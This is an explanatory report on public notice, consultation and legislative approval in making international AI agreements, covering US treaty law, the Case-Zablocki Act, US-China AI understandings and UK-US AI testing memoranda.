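# Public notice, consultation and legislative approval in the making of international AI agreements

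## How governments bind themselves, and where the public and legislatures can step in

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a commitment that two or more governments make to each other about how they will develop, test, trade or use AI systems. Some proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Like agreements on trade or weapons, AI agreements range from joint statements with no legal force to treaties that courts apply. Before committing, a government may announce its plans, invite public comments, consult legislators or ask them to vote, or it may do none of these. Critics think these steps prevent useful agreements, while defenders think they are the main protection against bad ones.

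In international law, a "treaty" is any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. American law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that go to the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study written for the Senate, explains. These are called Article II treaties, after the part of the Constitution that provides for them.

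### From mandate to withdrawal

A treaty usually begins with a negotiating mandate, the instructions a government gives its negotiators before talks open. American officials follow the Circular 175 procedure, set out in the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006). They need written authorisation even for exploratory talks on a treaty or other significant agreement, and the request must describe any plans for consulting Congress and the public. Officials offer an opportunity for public comment only when the Secretary of State believes circumstances permit. If notice is given at this stage, legislators and affected companies can still change the aims before anyone has made concessions, but the other government may learn those aims too.

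A legislature can also propose its own aims. Non-binding resolutions in Congress helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the World Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Ordering a president to negotiate is harder. Justice Department lawyers maintain that Congress cannot dictate the time, scope or objectives of talks, and a federal appeals court held that a law requiring the Secretary of State to negotiate a convention on sea turtles violated the separation of powers. But Congress can offer a faster vote to a president who follows its objectives.

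During negotiation, governments exchange drafts, often in confidence. Members of Congress sometimes advise the negotiators or join delegations as observers. The public has a weaker role. The Administrative Procedure Act, which gives Americans a chance to comment on many government rules, exempts foreign affairs functions from key requirements and does not cover the president's own actions. Some statutes require consultation on particular subjects. Before a postal agreement, for example, the Secretary of State must meet advisory groups and consider the postal regulator's views, according to the Congressional Research Service. The general rules require less consultation for an AI agreement.

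Signing an agreement often does not yet bind the state, but it fixes the text and leaves the legislature less room to change it. The US Senate usually sees a treaty's terms only after signature. The Congressional Research Service describes how presidents then urge approval by arguing that rejection would wreck relations with the partner, that even a slight change would undo a delicate compromise, or that a deadline leaves no time for a long review. The problem is worse for treaties with many parties, because reopening negotiations may be impossible. Consultation that starts after signature can inform the vote but will seldom change the text.

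The state then seeks whatever approval its own law requires. In the United States, the Senate publishes a treaty's text on receiving it, and the Foreign Relations Committee usually considers the treaty within a year or two, holding a hearing and issuing a written report. Consent then requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate can attach conditions to it. A reservation changes what the United States undertakes to do and needs the other party's acceptance, while an understanding records how the United States interprets a clause.

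The US Senate rarely votes down a treaty. The Treaty of Versailles failed in March 1920 by 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds it needed, and over the next eighty years the Senate definitively rejected only three more treaties. Much more often, it leaves a treaty without a vote. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on how states make and end treaties, reached the Senate in November 1971 and was still in committee in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service. Counting only defeats therefore understates how often the two-thirds rule stops a treaty. Other legislatures have different powers. British law, for example, gives Parliament a chance to object to a treaty but does not require a vote of approval.

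Ratification is the act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. In the United States, the president ratifies treaties and may still decline to do so after the Senate has consented. A treaty between two governments enters into force when they exchange their instruments of ratification, and one with many parties when the required number have deposited theirs. Legislators may also have a further say, because both houses of Congress must pass any funding or change in domestic law needed to carry out the treaty.

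Congress can also pass a report-and-wait law, which requires the executive to submit an agreement's text to Congress and wait for a set period before the agreement takes effect. Some of these laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others keep it out of force until Congress passes a law approving it.

An amendment counts as a new agreement and ordinarily goes through the same procedure as the original, unless the treaty provides for a simpler one. This matters for AI because the technology changes quickly. If a treaty on AI contained technical limits, its drafters would have to choose between sending each revision back to legislators and letting officials make revisions themselves.

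Withdrawal is the stage of treaty-making with the loosest rules in American law, because the Constitution does not mention it. Presidents have ended treaties after a resolution of Congress, after action by the Senate, and on their own, even though joining a treaty can require the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. A legislature that wants a say over withdrawal would do well to ask for it while the treaty still needs its consent.

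### The four American routes

An Article II treaty is one of four ways the United States makes international commitments. A congressional-executive agreement is also binding, but it requires only a simple majority in each house. Congress may approve the finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, or authorise a class of agreements in advance. Some advance authority is very broad. The Foreign Assistance Act, for example, lets the president supply military aid on whatever terms he chooses. The CLOUD Act is much stricter, allowing data-sharing agreements only with countries that have robust privacy protections.

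The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) reports that Congress authorised most executive agreements beforehand by statute. The first of these was made under a 1792 law that allowed the Postmaster General to make arrangements with foreign post offices. An agreement can therefore have the backing of Congress even if no sitting member has voted on it or read it.

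The president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress, relying only on the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces or recognizing foreign governments. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Such an agreement is as binding as any other under international law, but its status in domestic law is less certain, and the limited case law suggests that it cannot override an earlier act of Congress.

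Non-binding instruments, such as memoranda, joint statements and other political commitments, create no legal obligation but can carry considerable political weight. In 1975, for example, 35 states signed the Helsinki Accords, a non-binding agreement that dealt with borders and human rights. US presidents claim the power to make such commitments without asking Congress. Since September 2023, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to report the significant ones to Congress, with exceptions for defence and intelligence (Curtis Bradley, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, 2024).

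About 94 percent of the binding international agreements the United States made from 1939 to 1989 were executive agreements, meaning they did not go to the Senate as treaties. The State Department counted 11,698 executive agreements and 702 Article II treaties in that period, according to a draft chapter of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law in The ALI Adviser. In the Constitution's first fifty years, the country made 27 executive agreements and 60 treaties.

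That 94 percent includes agreements that rest on a statute or an earlier treaty, as well as those that presidents make on their own authority. The same draft cites a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 in which 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on an earlier treaty and only 5.5 percent solely on the president's authority. Those figures are old and depend on how one classifies each agreement's legal basis. Bradley and two colleagues examined thousands of the executive branch's statements of authority from 1989 to 2017 and found many of them debatable and some highly doubtful. The counts also give a routine aid agreement the same weight as a major trade pact, and they leave out non-binding instruments.

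In practice the executive branch chooses the route. Its lawyers weigh eight factors, including the risks to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation, past practice, Congress's preference and the need for speed. These factors are so broad that the State Department has wide discretion. Past practice narrows it somewhat, since agreements on mutual defence, extradition, taxation and most arms control have usually gone to the Senate, while recent trade agreements have gone to both houses. AI agreements have a short history, so past practice gives the lawyers less guidance.

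Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution limits the choice (Stephen Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). Laurence Tribe argued that significant agreements must go through the Senate, whereas Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that approval by both houses had become a complete alternative. Others go further and say that a president needs no specific authorisation if existing law already allows the executive to carry out the agreement and Congress has not expressly opposed it. Courts have not settled the matter. When opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement for bypassing the Senate, an appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question outside its reach. A legislator who thinks the president has picked the wrong route will probably have to contest the decision in Congress.

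### The European Union and China

The European Union requires a formal decision before negotiations begin. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission, the Union's executive, normally recommends talks, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises them and may issue directives to the negotiator. The Council later decides whether to sign the agreement and whether to conclude it, the Union's equivalent of ratifying it. Before concluding many agreements, the Council needs the European Parliament's consent, including in fields where the two ordinarily legislate together. They passed the AI Act this way, so a binding agreement covering the same ground would need Parliament's consent. Parliament can reject an agreement but cannot amend it. On some other subjects it only gives an opinion, and it has no formal say on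 agreements purely about foreign and security policy, although Article 218 entitles it to be fully informed at every stage. Where an agreement also touches powers that the member states have kept, they normally ratify it as well.

China's constitution gives the power to conclude treaties to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists what must go to the Standing Committee, including treaties on peace, territory and extradition, and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval. The State Council also decides whether to open talks on treaties made in the country's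 name. The 1990 law contains no general duty to consult the public. The Standing Committee works under the leadership of the Communist Party, so its formal power to reject a treaty is weaker evidence than the US Senate's that rejection is a real possibility.

### Jay and Hamilton on the treaty power

American arguments about the role of the public and legislatures in treaty-making go back to *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays supporting the proposed Constitution. In *The Federalist 64*, John Jay (1788) argued that treaty talks sometimes need "perfect secrecy and immediate dispatch". He thought people with useful intelligence might trust a president to protect them but would not trust the Senate, and still less a large popular assembly. Speed mattered to him because a lost battle, the death of a prince or the removal of a minister could end an opportunity within days or even hours.

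Jay was defending a two-thirds Senate vote, however, and he wanted only limited secrecy. He wrote that the matters most in need of secrecy and speed were usually the preparatory steps, which the president could handle alone before calling on the Senate. His argument supports keeping informants and early soundings secret, but gives much less support to hiding a finished text from the people who must approve it. Jay also claimed that the country had often suffered from a lack of secrecy and speed, but he named no negotiation that failed for that reason.

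Three weeks later Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 75*, argued that it would be "utterly unsafe and improper" to give a president the whole treaty power. He reasoned that a hereditary king has too much at stake in his country to sell it, but a president serves four years and may then return to a modest private life, so he might betray the national interest for money or a foreign power's help. Hamilton also opposed giving the power to the Senate alone, because a mere servant of the Senate would carry less weight abroad than the nation's constitutional representative.

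Hamilton wanted to limit the approvals a treaty needed. He argued for excluding the House of Representatives because its membership was too large and changed too often for steady policy, secrecy or speed. He also opposed requiring two-thirds of all senators instead of two-thirds of those present, since absences could bring that rule close to unanimity and let a minority govern the majority. Modern practice departs from his view both by including the House in congressional-executive agreements and by letting the president make sole executive agreements, a power Hamilton would not have given to one person.

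The founders' plan also relied on the Senate giving early advice on treaties, a practice that soon faded. At the time, governments generally felt obliged to ratify a treaty if their negotiators had followed instructions, so the Senate had to help shape those instructions to have any real influence. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate to consult it about treaties with the Southern Indians and, by observers' accounts, left so frustrated that he vowed never to return for that purpose. Presidents came to submit finished treaties instead, and the Senate's influence shifted from the instructions to the final vote.

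The dispute over speed is also one reason the Vienna Convention stalled. In 1972 the Foreign Relations Committee wanted to attach a statement that no treaty, in the broad international sense, would be valid for the United States without the Senate's consent or approval by law. The State Department objected. According to the Congressional Research Service, it told the committee in 1986 that such a rule would stop presidents from concluding agreements quickly and from securing another government's concessions immediately. This is Jay's argument for speed with a claim about bargaining added. However, the theory of two-level bargaining, which treats talks abroad and approval at home as one problem, holds that a demanding legislature can sometimes help a negotiator.

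### Questions for every case

Arguments of this kind need cases, and the same three questions apply to each. The first is who was told, and when. Notice before a negotiating mandate is agreed gives people a chance to change the aims, while notice after signature mostly tells them what has happened. The second is who was consulted. A private briefing for committee leaders differs from an open call for comments, and either may come too late to affect the text. The third is who could refuse, which depends on both the formal rule and what happens if legislators do nothing.

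Studies of how long agreements take to make need to separate approval time from negotiating time, or legislatures will be blamed for delays that negotiators caused. How long an agreement lasts is also hard to interpret. It may outlive the government that made it because legislative approval gave it stronger support, or only because it required so little that nobody had a reason to leave.

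## US–China understandings on AI and the duty to report them to Congress

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Since 2024 their leaders have reached a series of informal understandings about it, none of which needed a vote in Congress. American law requires the government to report some such commitments to Congress after making them, but that requirement may not cover the most recent understanding.

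### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the point in its written account of the meeting. The commitment was narrow, and the leaders created no body to follow up on it.

After President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would discuss how to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. The Wall Street Journal first reported the plan.

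Officials held the first talks in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, and that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. The talks made AI part of a trade relationship that the Treasury managed on the American side.

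Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at a summit in Washington a few days later. Late on 25 September, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

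Much of the substance is still unsettled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. The threshold matters to American companies and legislators because it will determine how much Beijing learns about failures in American systems.

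Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also said the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

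Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

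These rules would be quite different in practice. A rule about any military decision could cover a drone's choice of target, while a rule about launching major operations might leave everything after the launch to machines. Bessent also did not say what counts as involvement, which could include an officer approving a list of targets in a few seconds.

No written statement issued after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His statement is compatible with Bessent's account but does not specifically address military decisions. The best public evidence for the terms is therefore a television interview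 with a member of one government.

The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reported. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### What legislators knew and asked for

Senators had some notice of the talks because Bessent announced them four months before they began. Their first reactions did not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to a dialogue but needed to know more about it. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach and hoped for some kind of international agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought the talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

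On 23 September, 17 senators wrote to Trump about the Washington summit. They urged him to discuss standards for developing and testing AI, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying whatever the two countries agreed. A press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, described the letter as a call for a formal agreement.

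The letter came late, after Bessent and He had held their first dialogue and agreed on the incident channel, and just before the summit. The senators wrote that they were responding to public reporting about the administration's plans, which suggests they were relying on the press. They may also have had private briefings, since officials often brief legislators without announcing it.

In the passages that the committee's Democrats quoted, the senators asked for more ambitious talks but did not ask the president to consult Congress, send it a text or submit an agreement for approval. That is a reasonable priority for legislators who fear there will be no agreement at all, but it left the administration free to meet their request without showing Congress the arrangement.

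The outcome also fell some way short of what they wanted. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. While he holds that view, informal understandings may be the only kind possible.

### What the Case-Zablocki Act requires

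Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after learning that presidents had made agreements without telling it. A subcommittee created in 1969 to study American security commitments abroad had discovered several such agreements, on military aid and bases, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency. Senator Clifford Case responded with a bill. As enacted, it required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than an Article II treaty within 60 days of its entry into force, but it gave Congress no power to reject an agreement.

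The Act became more important in the 1980s. Many statutes that let presidents make agreements had also let one or both houses of Congress cancel those agreements, but the Supreme Court held that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this left reporting as Congress's next-best means of oversight.

Presidents could still avoid the Act by making commitments that were not legally binding. In 2022 Congress closed part of that gap by extending the Act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The procedure now works as follows:

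1. An agency that concludes a binding agreement or a qualifying non-binding instrument has 15 days to send the text and its legal basis to the State Department.
2. During the month after the one in which the agency concluded it, the State Department must send the text to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the two foreign affairs committees. It must also describe in detail the legal authority for the commitment.
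3. The department must report again in the month after the commitment takes effect, and say whether carrying it out will require new laws or regulations.
4. Within 120 days of the commitment taking effect, the department must publish the text and the legal authority on its website. Classified documents, certain military matters and some other categories are exempt.

Congress now often sees an agreement earlier than it did under the 1972 rule, because months or years can pass between signature and entry into force. Congress still has no right to see a draft. When a non-binding instrument takes effect at once, Congress receives the report after it is already in effect.

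According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), one of the two ways a non-binding instrument can qualify for reporting to Congress is if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. State Department regulations list factors for judging this, including whether the instrument is important to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, affects the rights of people in the United States, or is of interest to Congress or the public.

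Alternatively, the chair or the most senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can make an instrument reportable by writing to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The administration included the diplomatic notes in its May report, so one legislator from the minority party obtained a text without having to win a vote. The definition also covers instruments still under negotiation, so a committee leader could write before a summit to tell the administration that it will have to report the result.

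The Act also requires the government to put the substance of "oral international agreements" in writing so that it can report them. State Department officials told GAO that American agencies do not make oral international agreements, and they reported none between October 2023 and March 2025.

The Act's largest exception is for non-binding instruments that take effect, or that the government implements, under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. This exception could matter a great deal, because the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, according to the Cato Institute.

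### The Shenzhen understanding under the Act

Nearly every part of this law is hard to apply to the understanding on military AI. The understanding is probably not binding, since Bessent described what humans and machines "should" do without mentioning legal obligations, definitions or a way to check compliance. China's account did not describe a specific military commitment.

If the leaders did intend to be bound, the law would fairly clearly require the State Department to write down the agreement's substance and send it to Congress, because the defence exception applies only to non-binding instruments. The exemption for military matters might still allow the department to keep the text off its website. A binding promise might also raise questions under a separate statute on arms limits.

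If the understanding is not binding, the next question is whether an oral promise can be an "instrument", a word that usually means a document. Congress wrote a rule for oral international agreements but did not extend it to non-binding instruments, which suggests that it had only written instruments in mind. The duty to send Congress the "text" also suggests that the instrument must be written.

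The word "instrument" can arguably be read more broadly. The definition includes instruments that are signed "or otherwise" become operative, so a signature is not essential. Congress also amended the Act because it was losing track of non-binding commitments, and letting two leaders avoid a report by writing nothing down would defeat that purpose. The narrower reading fits the words better, but it is disputable. A letter from a committee leader would not settle the question, because it makes an existing instrument reportable and cannot turn a conversation into an instrument.

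Significance would be the easiest part of the test to meet. The understanding concerns the conduct of war between the two leading AI powers, is new, and has attracted public interest. The administration would also struggle to call it insignificant after Bessent listed it among the main results of the trip.

The defence exception is harder to apply. Trump made the commitment as president and the Treasury Secretary announced it, so it did not obviously take effect under the Defense Department's authority. The State Department's standard explanation is that non-binding instruments rest on the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy, and on that view the exception would not apply.

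But the exception also covers instruments that the government *implements* under defence authority. Only the armed forces can keep a human involved in American military operations, and they would presumably do so through military orders and policies. Read literally, the exception could therefore cover the Shenzhen understanding even though no defence official negotiated it. The same reading would exempt many political commitments on weapons that a president makes in person, including the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, which may be more than Congress meant to exclude.

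If the Act does apply, the State Department must report the understanding to Congress by the end of December 2026. If the understanding took effect on the day the leaders met, the department must also publish it by 19 March 2027. If the department is silent after those dates, it will be hard to tell whether it missed a deadline or decided that it had nothing to report.

The incident channel is a more ordinary case because it is a new initiative in an important relationship, the White House announced it in writing, and civilian officials negotiated it. If the two governments recorded its terms in a shared document, that document probably qualifies under the Act. If Triolo is right that the channel requires companies to report incidents to the government, officials may need new legislation or regulations, in which case the Act would also require the State Department to tell Congress.

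### How well the State Department complies

These legal questions matter less if the State Department misses its deadlines. GAO found that the department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, and that 90 of them reached Congress late at one or both reporting stages. The late ones were late by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement from 4 November 2024 only at the end of March 2025, almost five months later.

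*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) reports that 88 of the 311 agreements were non-binding. Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, noted that the department handled these better than binding agreements, and GAO's figures support this.

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Congress | 223 | 88 |
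| Reported late | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38% | 78% |

Overall, the department met the deadline for about 53 percent of the commitments it had to publish. GAO estimated the publication rates from a sample of 156, so they have a margin of error of several percentage points.

GAO's figures exclude classified agreements, and GAO did not search for agreements that agencies had failed to report. A 100 percent publication rate for non-binding instruments therefore means only that the department published those it had reported to Congress. The rate does not measure how many understandings went unreported, which is the main concern with an unwritten one like Shenzhen's.

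The department's procedures make such gaps hard to find. Each month it asks more than 100 federal agencies for their qualifying non-binding instruments, but tells them to reply only if they have one, so it cannot tell whether an agency that doesn't reply has nothing to report or has ignored the request. Congress had also ordered the department to create a way for staff to report suspected violations, but as of May 2026 the department had not told staff where to send such reports.

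Officials gave mostly mundane reasons for the delays, such as waiting for signed copies to arrive by post, waiting for translations, or still discussing whether an instrument qualified. Staff turnover and clerical errors added to the delays. These explanations are plausible for routine agreements, but they also show that reporting is a low priority. Hollis observes that people build careers by negotiating agreements but get little thanks for reporting them.

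The legal explanations were also thin. For non-binding instruments, the department used a standard paragraph citing the president's power to represent the nation abroad, and a standard sentence saying it expected none of them to need new laws or regulations. It had not asked agencies for information on either point. For binding agreements, it usually cited specific authority, most often a statute, but the Congressional Research Service found that some of those statutes did not expressly authorise an agreement.

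GAO made seven recommendations, and the State Department accepted five. They included tracking late submissions, collecting legal authority for non-binding instruments and improving the website, where readers have to search dozens of files on four pages. The department refused to ask agencies to confirm periodically that they had reported everything, calling the idea unreasonable. It also said it already had procedures for publishing on time. GAO replied that the department had updated its regulations but had no written working procedures. GAO has the better argument on both points, since even an annual confirmation would take little work and would at least make someone responsible for an omission.

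*Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson 2026) reports that the department's publication of agreements got worse after the audit period. By July 2025 the department had published the texts of 20 binding agreements that year, only 7 of which the new administration had signed. It then largely stopped publishing them, at about the time it dismissed many employees, and resumed only in part. By March 2026 it had not published the text of any binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. Anderson is a lawyer for the plaintiff, the Lawfare Institute, but his account rests on archived copies of the department's website that others can check.

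### The Lawfare Institute's lawsuit

The Lawfare Institute, a non-profit that publishes analysis of national security law, sued the State Department in March 2026. It named at least nine agreements that it believed the department should have published, including a minerals deal with Ukraine and arrangements for Costa Rica and Panama to accept deported migrants. The department asked the court to dismiss the case.

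On 31 August Chief Judge James Boasberg allowed most of the lawsuit to continue, in an opinion available as Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). He held that the institute could sue because the law entitled it to information that the department allegedly withheld. The department argued that other agencies might not have handed over the texts. Boasberg answered that the Act makes the State Department responsible for publishing them, with no exception for that situation. He also rejected staff cuts as a sufficient excuse.

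In this ruling, Boasberg had to assume that the institute's factual claims were true, so he did not find that the department had broken the law. He dismissed the claim that the department had adopted a general policy of ignoring the Act, because the institute had offered too few facts to support it. He also dismissed a request for a writ ordering officials to comply, since ordinary administrative law already offered a remedy.

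The case can therefore continue over particular agreements that the institute has identified. That works for a minerals deal that both governments have discussed in public, but is less useful for commitments that nobody outside government knows about. In a challenge over Shenzhen, there may also be no text to publish.

One line in the opinion could count against such a challenge. In summarising the Act, Boasberg described the defence exception as covering non-binding agreements "relating to" the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That wording is looser than the statute's and would clearly cover an understanding about military AI. But he was giving background and did not need to decide what the exception means, so another court could read it more narrowly.

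### Speed, flexibility and consent

Governments can make informal understandings faster than binding agreements and can usually end them immediately, without legal penalties, as Hollis explains. The US government defended them in a 2025 submission to the United Nations' International Law Commission, praising the flexibility of making political commitments with few procedural requirements, the Congressional Research Service reports. Flexibility is particularly useful for AI because officials may need to change the incident threshold as they learn what AI agents can do.

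Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the two countries could achieve given their current relationship, according to VOA. He thought dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution likewise thought that a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. If they are right, requiring two-thirds of the Senate to consent could prevent a useful hotline from opening.

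The need for speed is a weaker argument against notice and consultation. Governments can take months to decide which events require an alert, even if an alert about a runaway AI system must be sent within minutes. Four months passed between Bessent's announcement in May and the first dialogue in September, and another two before Shenzhen. Officials could have briefed the foreign affairs committees or invited companies to comment on the incident threshold without delaying anything. The administration had already announced the subject of the talks, so a briefing about its general aims would have revealed little to China.

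The Act allows the State Department to add a classified annex to a report, and in practice the department delivers classified agreements to Congress on paper. A president could therefore show legislators the terms on military AI without publishing them, so the need for confidentiality does not explain a failure to report afterwards either.

Defenders can also say that the stakes are low because a non-binding promise gives Congress little to approve, but that depends on whether the promise changes American plans. If the American armed forces already intended to keep humans involved in every major operation, the United States gives up nothing. If they alter their plans because of the understanding, the president has accepted a limit on American forces in exchange for a Chinese promise that nobody has defined or can verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, told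 VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He agreed with the understanding's aim but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans. A written text that defined those decisions would be useful even if Congress never voted on it.

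The Cato Institute objects to informal deals on broader constitutional grounds. It argues that reporting is a poor substitute for consent, because a report tells Congress what the president has done but gives it no chance to refuse. For a treaty, the president must persuade two-thirds of the senators present that the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The institute also finds it odd that, under the Act, whether a non-binding instrument will need new legislation is considered only after the executive has concluded it, since only Congress can pass that legislation and should therefore have a say beforehand.

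This objection is strongest when an understanding commits the country to something burdensome or hard to reverse, and weaker when two governments agree to answer each other's calls. Requiring the same consent for both would take up the Senate's time and encourage presidents to put even less in writing. It would also not cover a commitment that a president could carry out under existing powers and chose not to call an agreement.

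The Cato Institute proposes two intermediate remedies. Congress could make more use of report-and-wait laws. It could also automatically block money for carrying out any agreement that the executive reports late, and require a vote to lift the block. Congress restricted funds for late-reported agreements in 1988–1989 and 2005–2007, but those restrictions ended as soon as the executive sent the text, so the penalty for delay was small. Hollis also doubts that officials have enough incentive to report without some threat to funding.

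Both remedies suit the incident channel better than the Shenzhen understanding. The channel will need staff, money and written rules, and Congress can ask to see all of these before the channel opens. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions may need no new money, and a waiting period cannot begin until someone submits a text. For understandings of that kind, Congress would first have to amend the Act to extend its rule on oral agreements to significant non-binding commitments. It would also have to say whether the defence exception applies when the president makes the commitment personally.

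## British–American technology memoranda and the limits of parliamentary scrutiny

The two best-known agreements on AI between Britain and the United States are a 2024 memorandum on testing AI models and the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025. Both are in writing, but they are no more binding than the understandings between Washington and Beijing. American law requires the State Department to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, while British law gives Parliament no right to see them.

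### The testing institutes' memorandum

In November 2023 the two governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and said the institutes would work together. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on this cooperation.

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges and share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and their contracts. The two governments intended to work with other countries on standards for testing frontier AI.

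The verb "intend" recurs throughout the summary. Diplomats use it to avoid creating obligations. The wording matters because a memorandum can otherwise look much like a treaty, as the lawyer Jill Barrett explained in evidence to a Commons committee.

The November announcement gave Parliament and AI companies five months' notice of the general aim, but neither government appears to have published a draft or invited comments. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). Donelan informed Parliament 15 days after signing, in the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). She signed on Easter Monday, so the holiday may explain part of the delay.

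The partnership has lasted fairly well. The original plan was to test a publicly accessible model, but in late 2024 the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes later changed their names, and new governments in London and Washington endorsed their cooperation in the 2025 deal. But the memorandum gave the institutes no power over developers. In September 2026, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* (The Business Times) noted reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

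### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The memorandum of understanding, published by the White House, lists eight areas of cooperation on AI, including joint research programmes, AI for space missions, workforce training, and exports of chips, data centres and models. The governments also intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to have their testing institutes exchange staff and work towards best practices for measuring what models can do.

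The memorandum expressly creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spending money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two agree on another date. A ministerial working group was to meet within six months of the memorandum coming into operation.

The deal would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, an outline trade agreement the two countries had reached in May. Cooperation on AI research therefore depended on talks about tariffs and market access.

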